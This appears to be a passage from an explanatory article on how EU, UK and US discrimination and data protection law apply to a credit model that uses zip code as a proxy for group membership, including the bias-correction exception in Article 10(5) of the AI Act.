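Data protection is a bigger problem, because EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These developers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access to the data, not pass them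 to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

Sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so a lender that wants to remove the effects of sex faces only the ordinary data protection rules. A lender concerned about race would have a good argument that it needs the exception in Article 10(5), because it can't tell from the blind loan data how much of the 0.076 is borrowed. But the exception only permits the lender to process the data, and doesn't establish that the resulting model complies with discrimination law.

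### One lender under each law

Suppose the blind lender sets interest rates in proportion to predicted risk, and as a result group 1 pays more on average. The lender uses zip code because zip code predicts default, and nobody intended to charge group 1 more.

| Law | How it would probably treat zip code | Would the lender have to justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB now reads it | Neutral, since nobody adopted it as a proxy | No |
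| Fair Housing Act, if the loans are mortgages | Neutral, with a possible disparate impact | Yes |
| New Jersey's rule | Neutral, with a possible disparate impact | Yes, and according to the bankers' suit it must also prove that no less discriminatory method would work |
| California's definition, if it covered loans | A proxy, if 80% accuracy is close enough | Yes, if its use has a discriminatory effect |
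| UK law | Neutral, since a fifth of the people in B belong to group 0 | Yes, as possible indirect discrimination |
| EU law | Probably neutral, since the link is statistical | Yes, as possible indirect discrimination |

If a manager had instead chosen zip code to keep group 1 away, the same weight of 0.076 would be evidence of disparate treatment in the United States and probably of direct discrimination in the UK and the EU. The model would be just as accurate, but the lender could no longer use that accuracy as a defense.

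Adding T to the model would also create a risk of disparate treatment or direct discrimination. But zip code could still count as a proxy under all of these laws even if the model also used T. In this respect, the laws are closer to the view that it doesn't matter whether the model uses T than to the view that the model must not use it. The requirement of an inextricable link is closer to the view that the model must in effect work out T, but it only determines when using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. Using a weaker proxy can still count as indirect discrimination.

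When the lender has to justify the model, it matters where zip code's weight comes from. The lender can defend 0.04 of that weight as the extra risk of lending in B. The other 0.036 is harder to defend, because the averaged model would nearly halve the gap between the groups while only modestly reducing accuracy. An American mortgage lender has the data on race to build that model, but it may answer that federal credit law forbids this. A lender could remove the gap without using T by predicting the same risk for everyone, but it would lose much more accuracy, and people in A would pay for a risk that comes from living in B.
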